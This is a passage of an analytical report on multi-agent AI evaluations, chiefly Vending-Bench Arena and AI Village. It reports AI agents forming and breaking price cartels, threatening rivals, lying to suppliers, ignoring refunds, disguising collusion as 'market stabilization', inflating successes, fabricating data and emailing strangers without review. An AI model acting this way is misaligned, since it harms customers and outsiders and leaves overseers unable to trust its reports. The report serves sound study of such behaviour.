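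Each of these contests needs its own interface. A common protocol would let a developer enter the same agent in many contests. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes one such protocol, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which sets out how agents find each other, agree on permissions, exchange structured messages and keep track of long tasks. The agents can use different models and software.

AgentBeats, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley, uses A2A for testing. A "green" agent judges the "purple" agent being tested. In a scientific computing example from *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026), the green agent sends a programming problem, the purple agent returns source code, and the green agent compiles and runs it. The green agent has no access to the purple agent's internal workings, and the purple agent can run on its owner's computers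 behind a firewall, so a company could enter a commercial agent without handing over the agent's own code.

More than 1,300 teams had joined the AgentBeats contest by January 2026, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Teams first built tests and then built agents to take them, with the last entries due in May. The winners Berkeley RDI announced that month included agents for fixing software and for cybersecurity. Those tasks test one agent at a time, so they don't show how the entries would treat each other. But a green agent could instead run a market and pass messages between purple agents from different teams.

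Such a market would be closer to an open ecosystem than either the MIT or the Concordia contest, because entrants would choose both the model and the scaffold. The organisers could separate the effects of the two by asking some teams to enter the same scaffold with two different models.

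## Vending-Bench Arena: competing shops and price agreements

Vending-Bench Arena compares models instead of agent designs, so every model uses the same scaffold. Models from different companies compete, each running a vending machine for a simulated year. The benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, is a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems and has also put models in charge of real shops. The Arena's 2026 rounds attracted attention mainly because agents agreed to keep prices up and then broke some of those agreements.

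### Running a vending machine for a year

The Arena grew out of a test for a single agent, now in its second version. The agent starts with $500 and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, has to manage stock, negotiate with suppliers, place orders, set prices and pay daily fees. Customers who receive faulty items ask for refunds, and the agent decides whether to pay. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, so any money the agent keeps by ignoring refund requests counts toward its score.

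Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent can therefore reach a high balance by buying carefully, regardless of how it treats its rivals.

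A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments), according to a RuntimeWire article summarised by TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, estimated in a conference talk summarised on AI Engineer that this is ten to a hundred times as long as some other tests of long tasks. No model can process that much text at once, so the agent has to compress its older messages and can lose details. Opus 4.8 did better when it reasoned less. Andon Labs suspects this was because its longest reasoning filled the available space and forced more than twice as many compressions.

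In the Arena, each model runs its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. In July's round they knew that their competitors were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could also report a rival to management for unfair behaviour. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so even a one-cent difference in price matters.

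### The agents' instructions

In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a run, Andon Labs told each agent to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" by the end of the year. *Andon Labs*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's safety documents, quotes another passage from the Arena tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In that passage, the agents were told that they were competing at the same location, that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", and that the management would shut down the others.

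So the agents were strongly instructed to make money, faced a threat if they made less than their rivals, and could contact those rivals privately. The rules don't seem to have banned price agreements. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that no rule prohibited coordinating prices, and went ahead.

### From February to May: agreements and honest dealing

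The February round matched Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 got all three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a website that cites Andon Labs' post on the round. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by lying that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had been ordering from others.

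Press coverage of this round often mentions five runs. In Futurism, for example, these are the solo runs in which Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, not five competitions in which it formed a cartel (a group of sellers that agree on prices). Its agreement with the three rivals is one documented case, so we can't use it to estimate how often Opus 4.6 forms cartels.

An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply in order to dictate its prices. This threat is harder to resist than a price agreement, because a shop that leaves a cartel still has goods to sell.

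In April, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), citing OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, described GPT-5.5's tactics as clean. This was true of how it treated suppliers and customers. The competing prices it cited in negotiations were real, and it refunded every customer who received a faulty item. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid none of its hundreds of refund requests. But Andon Labs, in its own account of the round, reported that GPT-5.5 also took part in price cartels, the only part of its conduct that the company considered somewhat concerning.

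Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in May. Andon Labs found no sign of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than those models had. It also took part in market allocation, where sellers divide up a market instead of competing for it. In one run it accepted an agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. If a drink cost the shop $1.50 and had been selling for $2.00, that increase would raise the profit per drink from $0.50 to $1.18.

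Opus 4.8 also threatened rivals that left an agreement. It told one that Opus 4.8 and another seller had larger reserves, and that the rival's shop would run out of money first in a price war. Some of its high prices were unrelated to collusion. It charged well above its competitors for Coke and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". An observer who saw only its prices might have mistaken this poor business decision for collusion.

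### June: Claude Fable 5

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished with less money than either competitor.

Five runs are too few to establish that GPT-5.5 refuses to join cartels on principle. If it joined a cartel in 45% of all runs, it would have about a 5% chance of joining none in five runs. It had also joined cartels in April, when it faced Opus 4.7. It may have refused in June because of who was asking, what they proposed or the state of its business at the time.

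Andon Labs acknowledged that five runs were few and added 24 more, not in the Arena but in a business simulation that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These runs appear to be the source of a figure that several news reports repeated. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap this large in either direction would arise about one time in ten. The result is decent evidence that Fable 5 colludes more often, though it only weakly supports a twofold difference.

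Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose price agreements. But Andon Labs found that even after adjusting for volume, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's. Together, the two ratios imply that Fable 5 sent at least twelve times as many coordination emails, so email volume explains some of the gap in cartels but probably not all of it.

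Fable 5 was unusually direct in its written reasoning about what it was doing. In one run, it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing price fixing to a rival called Owen and noted that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it planned to sell stock to a competitor to make the competitor dependent on it, much as Mythos Preview had done.

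### July: an agreement one cent deep

The July round matched Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026).

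TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke truces, and that it invented supplier bids and ignored refunds, so Sol was not clearly the least trustworthy agent. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A few more runs could reverse Sol's lead of about $400 over Opus 5.

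Opus 5 colluded in the Arena but lost to Sol. It ended with about $4,200 less than the $11,182 it averaged over five solo runs, where it had no other agents to collude with. Some reports wrongly named it the winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the solo average as the highest average balance in the competition, and RuntimeWire's headline credited Opus 5 with colluding to win.

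The round also complicates Anthropic's claim, made a day later, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The round's results and the claim could both be true, because Anthropic's measure averages over many kinds of situation, while the Arena tests one in which lying to a competitor can be profitable.

### What an undercutter gains

Suppose customers buy 300 bottles in a given period and always choose the cheapest seller. Each bottle costs $1.50. If all three sellers hold the $2.15 floor and share the customers equally, each earns:

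100 × ($2.15 − $1.50) = $65

If one of them charges $2.14 and takes every sale, it earns:

300 × ($2.14 − $1.50) = $192

The other two earn nothing. If nobody responds, the seller that breaks the agreement gives up one cent per bottle and nearly triples its profit.

The rivals can respond the next day. If both match $2.14, each seller earns $64, and any of them has a reason to try $2.13. The cuts can continue until a bottle sells for barely more than it cost. A seller that expects this has to choose between earning $192 once and earning $65 in every remaining period. Holding the floor earns less than undercutting if two periods remain ($130), but slightly more if three remain ($195). Over a year of trading, an agent that cares only about its own balance should therefore usually keep the agreement, provided it believes that the others will too and that they would punish a breach.

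The sellers all know when the year-long simulation ends, which weakens that reasoning. No one can punish a seller for undercutting in the last period. If the sellers expect each other to undercut then, they have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same argument applies to each earlier period. People in experiments rarely reason this far ahead, and language models may not either, but agreements should still become more fragile as the year runs out.

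An undercutter also needs 300 bottles in stock to take all 300 sales. With only 150, it would earn $96 and leave the other 150 customers to its rivals, who would make $48.75 each. If demand were so high that all three machines sold out anyway, as Sol promised, cutting the price to $2.14 would gain no customers and earn Sol a cent less per bottle, unless selling out first let it restock sooner. Sol's behaviour therefore suggests that it didn't fully believe its promise.

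The calculation changes again if agents care about outlasting their rivals. Their ranking stays the same whether they keep an agreement that earns each of them $65 or fight a price war that earns them nothing. An agent that undercuts the others finishes $192 ahead of both. For an agent that wants only to rank first, a price floor is mainly useful for making the others charge more than it does. The threat of shutdown pushes agents towards this goal, while the instruction to maximise the balance gives them a reason to keep a profitable agreement. Sol made its proposal and then immediately cut its price, which is what a seller that cared only about its rank would do.

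Andon Labs could test this explanation by running the same models with and without the shutdown threat, then comparing how many agreements they make and how long the agreements last. If the threat matters as much as the arithmetic suggests, removing it should reduce breaches and might even increase collusion.

### A disposition, an order or a game

People who read the results as evidence of a disposition to collude can point to differences between models. In June's five runs, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked under the same rules and instructions, so the instructions can't explain why one proposed agreements, one accepted them and one refused. Models have also differed in their reasons for declining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it declined to collude because "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined, it usually seemed to fear a penalty.

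Knowing about a disposition that depends on penalties still helps predict how an agent will behave when it thinks nobody is watching. But there is little evidence that agents have stable dispositions. GPT-5.5 joined cartels in one round and rejected them in another. Each round also included a different set of models, so an agent's behaviour may have changed because of the other models in the round.

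A more charitable explanation is that the agents were obeying their instructions. A person whose employer said "do whatever it takes" might reasonably ask what the employer meant, but the agents had nobody to ask. If that's right, the Arena mainly measures how literally a model takes an extreme instruction. But the models didn't always take it literally. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and GPT-5.5 paid every refund. Each model judged for itself which ways of making money were acceptable, and Fable 5 treated price fixing as acceptable even though it had called it illegal. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 judges an act by how easily someone could detect it, not by how much harm it does, but one refused fraud and a handful of lies are too few cases to support that.

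The third possibility is that the agents knew they were playing a game, in which case their behaviour may not show how they would act outside it. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and nobody lost money. Anthropic (2026) found that the underlying model often recognised tests but did not always mention this in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 also referred to the simulation, justifying one agreement on the grounds that the simulation allowed messages between competitors.

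This reading is a weaker excuse than it seems. Players of a bluffing game agree to be bluffed, but the Arena's rules didn't tell agents to expect lies from one another. Fable 5 had said that price fixing was wrong "even in a simulation", so the fictional setting alone can't have convinced it that price fixing was acceptable. Models also produce plausible reasons for actions they already lean towards, and a remark about the simulation may be one of these. The written reasoning shows that the idea occurred to the model, but it doesn't establish that the model would have acted differently in a real shop.

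Some agents may have broken price agreements because they forgot them. An agent that compresses its memory several times in a year may lose the sentence in which it promised to hold a price, and then undercut its partner without meaning to break the agreement. Forgetting can't explain Sol's cut to $2.14, which came straight after the others agreed, but it could explain any breach that came weeks after a promise. Checking this would require a record of the memory available to the agent when it changed the price.

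The instructions and the game apply to every agent in the Arena, so they probably explain why collusion was so common there, but they can't explain why some models started cartels and others refused. The best explanation for that is still a difference between the models, though nobody yet knows how large or stable it is.

### Pricing experiments with fewer moving parts

Andon Labs identifies cartels from what agents write. Economists who study pricing software often have no messages to read, because programs can keep prices high without exchanging a word. They compare profits with two benchmarks instead, what the sellers would earn if they competed fully and what they would earn if they acted as a single firm:

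profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (single-firm profit − competitive profit)

In the drinks example, full competition drives profits to about zero, and the three sellers earn $195 together under the $2.15 floor. Suppose a single firm would do best by charging $2.50 and selling 240 bottles, for a profit of $240. The profit gain from the floor is then 195 ÷ 240, or 81%. Andon Labs could calculate this for the Arena if it published the demand behind each sale. The result would help distinguish a cartel that harmed customers from one that only talked about it.

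*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used this measure to study simple programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. Opus 4.8 put this kind of threat in an email, whereas Calvano's programs carried it out without understanding what they were doing.

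In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the learning programs with agents running on GPT-4. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds, saw the results of earlier rounds and kept notes for themselves. They too could not contact each other, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. The researchers then changed a few words in the instructions. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more products charged less than agents told to avoid undermining their profits, though both groups stayed above the competitive price. The agents' notes suggested that fear of price wars helped keep prices high.

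In these experiments, an ordinary instruction to earn long-run profits was enough to produce high prices, so deleting "whatever it takes" from Andon Labs' prompt might not end the collusion in the Arena. Rewording the prompt for the same model also made a substantial difference, as it did in the MIT competition, so the Arena's comparison of models may not hold under another prompt.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of communication directly in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. In their simulated market, buyers and sellers both made offers, and the researchers varied whether sellers could message each other. Sellers colluded more when they could. Their tendency to collude also differed between models and changed under pressure from authority figures or when someone was monitoring the market. These results suggest that both the model and its circumstances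 affect collusion, and that the Arena's email system contributes to its cartels.

Controlled studies of this kind leave out most of what makes the Arena interesting, such as having to find suppliers, remember a promise for months or decide whether to rescue a rival that has run out of stock. But the Arena changes too many things between rounds for anyone to isolate a cause. Andon Labs could keep the full simulation and change one feature at a time, switching off the email system first. If prices stayed high without email, banning messages between competitors would do little to protect customers.

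NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 declined another agent's invitation to join a cartel, saying it could not and would not fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Shops often match rivals' prices, and doing so without an agreement is normally legal. But if the rivals' prices were already high, customers would pay the same as under a cartel, and a market operator who searched the emails for collusion would find only the refusal.

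## AI Village: models from several companies sharing one workspace

In AI Village, agents that run on different companies' models work on the real internet, usually towards a shared goal, whereas the competing shops in Vending-Bench Arena exist only in a simulation. AI Digest, a project of the US non-profit Sage, has run AI Village every weekday since April 2025 and lets the public watch the agents' screens, messages and reasoning.

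### How the Village works and how it grew

Every agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account for email and documents, and access to a group chat. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains the cycle that each agent repeats. The agent receives a prompt that describes its situation and tools, followed by its memory and the latest events, including messages from other agents. It then picks one action, such as clicking a point on the screen, running a command or posting in the chat. The Village's server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt.

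After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent then starts a new session with these notes added to its older memory. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so an agent can spend months working from summaries of its earlier summaries.

AI Digest sets a goal by posting a message in the chat. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025. A new goal came every one to four weeks, and each ran for 20 to 80 hours. By mid-2026, according to Binksmith, the agents usually received a new goal every Monday. The highest count of agents comes from *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, who followed the daily runs as an outside observer.

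| Period | Agents | Hours a day | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| 2026, probably after June | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The first four agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined three weeks later, according to AI Digest's timeline, and models from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI followed. In 2026 the operators began splitting the agents between two chat rooms. One has the most capable model from each of the leading companies plus the best open model, and the other has the remaining agents. This lets the operators watch the newest models without distraction from older ones.

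In June 2026 the Village cost roughly $10,000 a month. With 15 agents each working 20 hours a week, that was about $8 per agent-hour.

### The contact list that never existed

In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and falsely claimed to have a budget and a phone. After weeks of failed searches, the operators told the agents to settle for a park.

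The agents now needed guests. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The other agents could easily have mistaken it for a real list that had lost its contents.

All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a log that a Claude model wrote, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. Several people in the chat repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed. An operator told them that they had not lost any responses to their sign-up form, and that one of them had probably made up the loss before they all recorded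 it. Claude Opus 4 then tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version added three venues. The agents accepted that there was no list only after these attempts.

Tekofsky estimates that the search took each agent more than eight of the 48 hours that the Village ran during this goal, or at least 32 hours in total. The event still took place, with 23 guests.

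Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents went along with what another agent told them. According to the recap, they also tended to take claims at face value and write them into their memories. Kozobarich explains that this is hard to undo because repeated summaries keep an agent's conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. For example, an agent might first note that o3 claims to have 93 contacts. If a later summary shortens this to "find the 93-person list", the agent no longer has a reason to ask whether o3 was right. If it checked with the other agents, they would all confirm the list because they had all heard about it from o3.

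The agents also had some reason to be wary of corrections from the chat, since visitors asked them for emails about budgies and urged them to look at cat pictures. But they should have been equally wary of o3's unsupported claims.

Newer models have shown the same weakness in reverse, by losing confidence in something true. Kozobarich describes a game in which agents built software together while randomly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it when Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs with the time of the message, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Other agents began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

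### A contest in which copying helped

In August 2025, seven agents competed to complete as many computer games as they could in five days. According to Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, o3 spent nearly the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. Its memory was enough to keep its own search going, but this time the other agents carried on playing because they didn't need the spreadsheet for their games.

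None of the agents completed a game, though some made progress after switching to a more suitable game that another agent had chosen. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper before copying Claude Opus 4 and playing 2048, a sliding number puzzle in which even random moves can earn a fair score. Sonnet reached 3,076 points and Opus 3,036.

Tekofsky reports that agents that copied others' choice of game scored higher totals than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the contest without letting agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it found. She doesn't give the scores from those runs, so it is unclear how much copying helped. The benefit also depended on which agent was copied. Grok 4 made no progress when it briefly followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, which GPT-5 was playing about as well as random clicking would.

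Copying another model's choice of game is safer than accepting a claim about a missing file, because the copier soon sees whether its score improves. A failed search for a file gives much weaker feedback, since the file could be in another folder. But copying made the contest a worse test of the individual models, because Sonnet's score partly reflects the game that Opus had found.

Taken at face value, the agents' reports of victory would make the contest look much more successful than it was. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won a game of Mahjong Solitaire without matching a single pair of tiles. Opus 4 announced a win at Minesweeper after flagging four of the ten mines. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), another log written by a Claude model, lists both games as completed and Opus 4.1 as the likely winner. AI Digest warns that these logs may contain mistakes,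 so researchers who use them would need to check such claims against the screenshots.

### Three hundred emails

The most serious false claims went to people outside the Village. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

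Some of the emails promoted a website that Opus 4.1 had built to help people find out which benefits they could claim. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, declining to use the site. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, but saved both it and Sonnet's claim to memory. Over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 inflated the story, eventually claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was rolling it out worldwide. Kozobarich quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

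The agents had gone along with the contact list claim, which hindered their work. The Heifer claim was useful to them, and Opus 4.1 kept exaggerating it even though its own notes contained the evidence against it. The agents also made false claims when no colleague had misled them. When they promoted a daily puzzle game, most wrote accurate emails at first but were making things up after five to ten. Opus told people that many teachers already used the game in class, and Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials.

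These emails are a poor basis for ranking the companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote only seven each. Gemini's were all truthful, while GPT-5's included the Heifer claim and invented endorsements. If the Claude agents had stopped at seven, their puzzle emails might have looked fairly accurate too, so Gemini's seven can't show how it would have behaved over a longer campaign.

### Sixty-four stated intentions

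When Tekofsky wrote about the emails in November 2025, the operators had not noticed any agent saying it intended to lie and then lying. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

That is about one summary in 1,700, but this rate may understate how often the agents lied. Many of their actions are routine steps, such as clicking a button, that give them little occasion to lie. The count also leaves out false claims an agent made without stating an intention. When Sonnet 3.7 invented figures for the puzzle game's popularity, its visible reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The agent may have intended to deceive, or it may have filled a gap in a typical marketing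 email without considering whether the figures were true.

Some of o3's false claims may instead come from its habit of making up plausible placeholders when it couldn't find the data it needed. Tekofsky suspects that it lost track of which data were fake as its memory shrank. A review that looks for stated intentions to deceive would miss these claims, even though they are just as misleading.

### What the experiment did to outsiders

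In December 2025, the operators asked the agents to do random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in a public record of code changes and sent him a long thank-you letter. Pike was furious. According to the Village's own summary, quoted in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, was among those who complained.

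Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, argues that the operators misunderstood the problem when they wrote about the autumn emails. They focused on the agents' mistakes, which anyone should expect. He objects that the agents were emailing strangers without any human review, which would take up the time of people uninvolved in the experiment even if every email were accurate. Some people also blamed Anthropic because the email to Pike came from "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic had no part in running the Village.

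Binksmith replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but the operators should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. The operators changed the agents' prompt to rule out unsolicited emails and told them to stop. Willison had first thought the operators should simply cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realised the agents would still need some instruction, because an agent with a web browser could sign up for a new account elsewhere.

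The operators added a stronger check in spring 2026. Before contacting someone, an agent must now submit the recipient and message to a team member, who approves the request only if the message offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated or ignored this value. Agents still don't need approval to reply to people who write to them or to contact AI agents outside the Village. But the rule depends on the agents' cooperation, since they have to request approval themselves before using their email accounts.

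The operators had intervened to protect outsiders before. In September 2025, when the agents recruited people for an experiment, the operators stopped them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. They had also closed the chat to the public in summer 2025 to protect the agents from outsiders. Later they removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months. These changes were sensible, but they mean that agents in 2026 worked under different conditions from those in 2025.

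### Two fundraisers and other poor yardsticks

The agents' first goal, in April 2025, was to raise money for charity, and they collected $1,984. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders a year later, about a quarter as much, and explains why this doesn't mean the models had become worse.

Most of the money in 2025 came from people who were following the agents' progress and could talk to them in the chat. By 2026 the chat was closed, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mainly to other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, but its readers were unlikely to donate. The rule against contacting strangers made it harder to reach potential donors.

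The totals are also small enough for a few donors to change the comparison. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), listed 16 supporters when it showed $505. Three more gifts of $500 would have put the second fundraiser ahead of the first, even if the agents had done nothing differently.

For weeks, the agents had also aimed too low because they thought the 2025 total was $232, a figure they had found on one of Sonnet's pages. When an operator corrected them, they accepted the real figure at once, according to AI Digest's log. This is encouraging after the contact list episode, though this mistake was easier to correct because the new figure only changed their target, and they didn't have to give up anything they believed they had made.

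Other results from the two years are also hard to compare. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) describes another event that agents organised in San Francisco, in June 2026. This time they had a $1,000 budget and a week's help from an experienced organiser, but 15 people came, compared with 23 the year before. Results in games, by contrast, seem to have improved. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with twelve wins in four days, whereas no agent had completed a game in 2025. But the agents chose their own games in both years, and a model wrote the log that records the twelve wins.

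Comparing agents that work on the same goal at the same time is more informative. During a chess tournament in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Sonnet 3.7 played 8. When the agents built a virtual museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made 8. Both agents faced the same rules and outside world, so the results support Tekofsky's claim that the newer model worked faster, but they don't show that its work was better. In the chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that had used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves.

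### What the operators say their design can't show

Tekofsky calls the events in the Village existence proofs, observations that a behaviour can occur, which do not say how often it does. One reason is that each model normally has a single agent with a single history, so nobody can tell which of its habits come from the model and which from its past. (Some agents' remarks about being in a simulation make their behaviour harder still to interpret.)

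Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of an agent's memory reinforcing a mistake. While running a merchandise store in summer 2025, it kept misclicking and recorded the results as faults in the website. These records led it to expect more faults, and it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. The operators told it to assume that such problems were its own mistakes. This helped for a while, but Gemini lost the advice as it rewrote its memory, and it went back to blaming the website. A fresh copy of the same model might never have developed this habit. To find out, the operators would have to start several copies with empty memories and count how many developed it.

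The Village's scaffold may also make models look less capable than they are. Its agents handle most tasks by operating a screen, as a person would, rather than with specialized tools. An agent that fails to send an email through Gmail's website might manage easily with a tool made for sending email. To check how much this matters, the operators added a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference between the two agents. That is reassuring for one fairly recent model, but it is only their general impression, and it is weak evidence about the early 2025 models, which were much worse at using a screen.

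The models also don't all work under exactly the same conditions. The operators give Gemini agents extra reminders to prevent errors those agents kept making. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works only through typed commands and sometimes has to ask other agents for help. These adjustments make the agents more useful but slightly weaken comparisons between companies' models.

Finally, agents affect one another's results, so a capable model can perform poorly because of the agents it works with. The search for o3's contact list took up every other agent's time, and Gemini's complaints about broken websites led other agents to doubt their own computers.

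### Is a group better than one agent?

The operators tried giving a few of the Village's goals to single agents, and Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. She doesn't name the goals or models, or say how the operators measured success, so this is weak evidence. If the result holds up, the extra agents either contributed little or wasted enough time to cancel out the help they gave.

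A fair test would also need a third condition, in which several agents work on the same goal without communicating. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of completing a task. If four agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Four agents that share a chat and succeed 50% of the time would do better than one agent but worse than four that never spoke to each other. A group that does only as well as one agent, as in Tekofsky's trials, would waste most of its extra attempts. This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently and that one success is enough. Agents with a common weakness would gain less from separate attempts, and some goals need a division of labour that separate agents can't provide.

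The June 2026 event shows a benefit and a drawback of agents working together. Claude Fable 5 joined the group partway through, tested the materials from the point of view of a shy guest, and found a broken web page and a sign with out-of-date times, which the agents then fixed. But more than once on the day of the event, two agents did the same job without realising it. Whether such checks are worth the duplicated work probably depends on the task and on how well the agents divide it.

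AI Digest has released more than a year of the agents' transcripts to researchers, and its *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them. Researchers could use the transcripts to trace how a claim spread or count how often agents corrected each other. To measure whether communication helped, they would need new runs in which agents pursued the same goals separately.

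## Emergence World: single-model and mixed societies compared

For Emergence World, the start-up Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town in spring 2026, four with single-model populations and one with a mixed population. This allows a comparison of how agents behave among others that run on the same model and how they behave in a mixed group. AI Village does not allow that comparison for its Claude or Gemini agents because it is a single mixed group.

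### How an agent stays alive

Each town has ten residents, more than 40 places and more than 120 tools, which let agents take actions ranging from writing a diary to setting a building on fire. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the library to do research and to the town hall to vote. Each agent has a record of past events, a diary and notes on its relationships with the other residents.

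An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it has to be at home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the other residents, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask a neighbour for credits or steal them. A theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, which may leave the victim unable to recharge.

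Residents make laws by voting. A proposal passes when 70% of them support it, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others. Proposals can add to the constitution, create a new resident or remove an existing one. According to Akkil and colleagues, residents die only through such a vote or by running out of energy, so a punch can't kill anyone directly.

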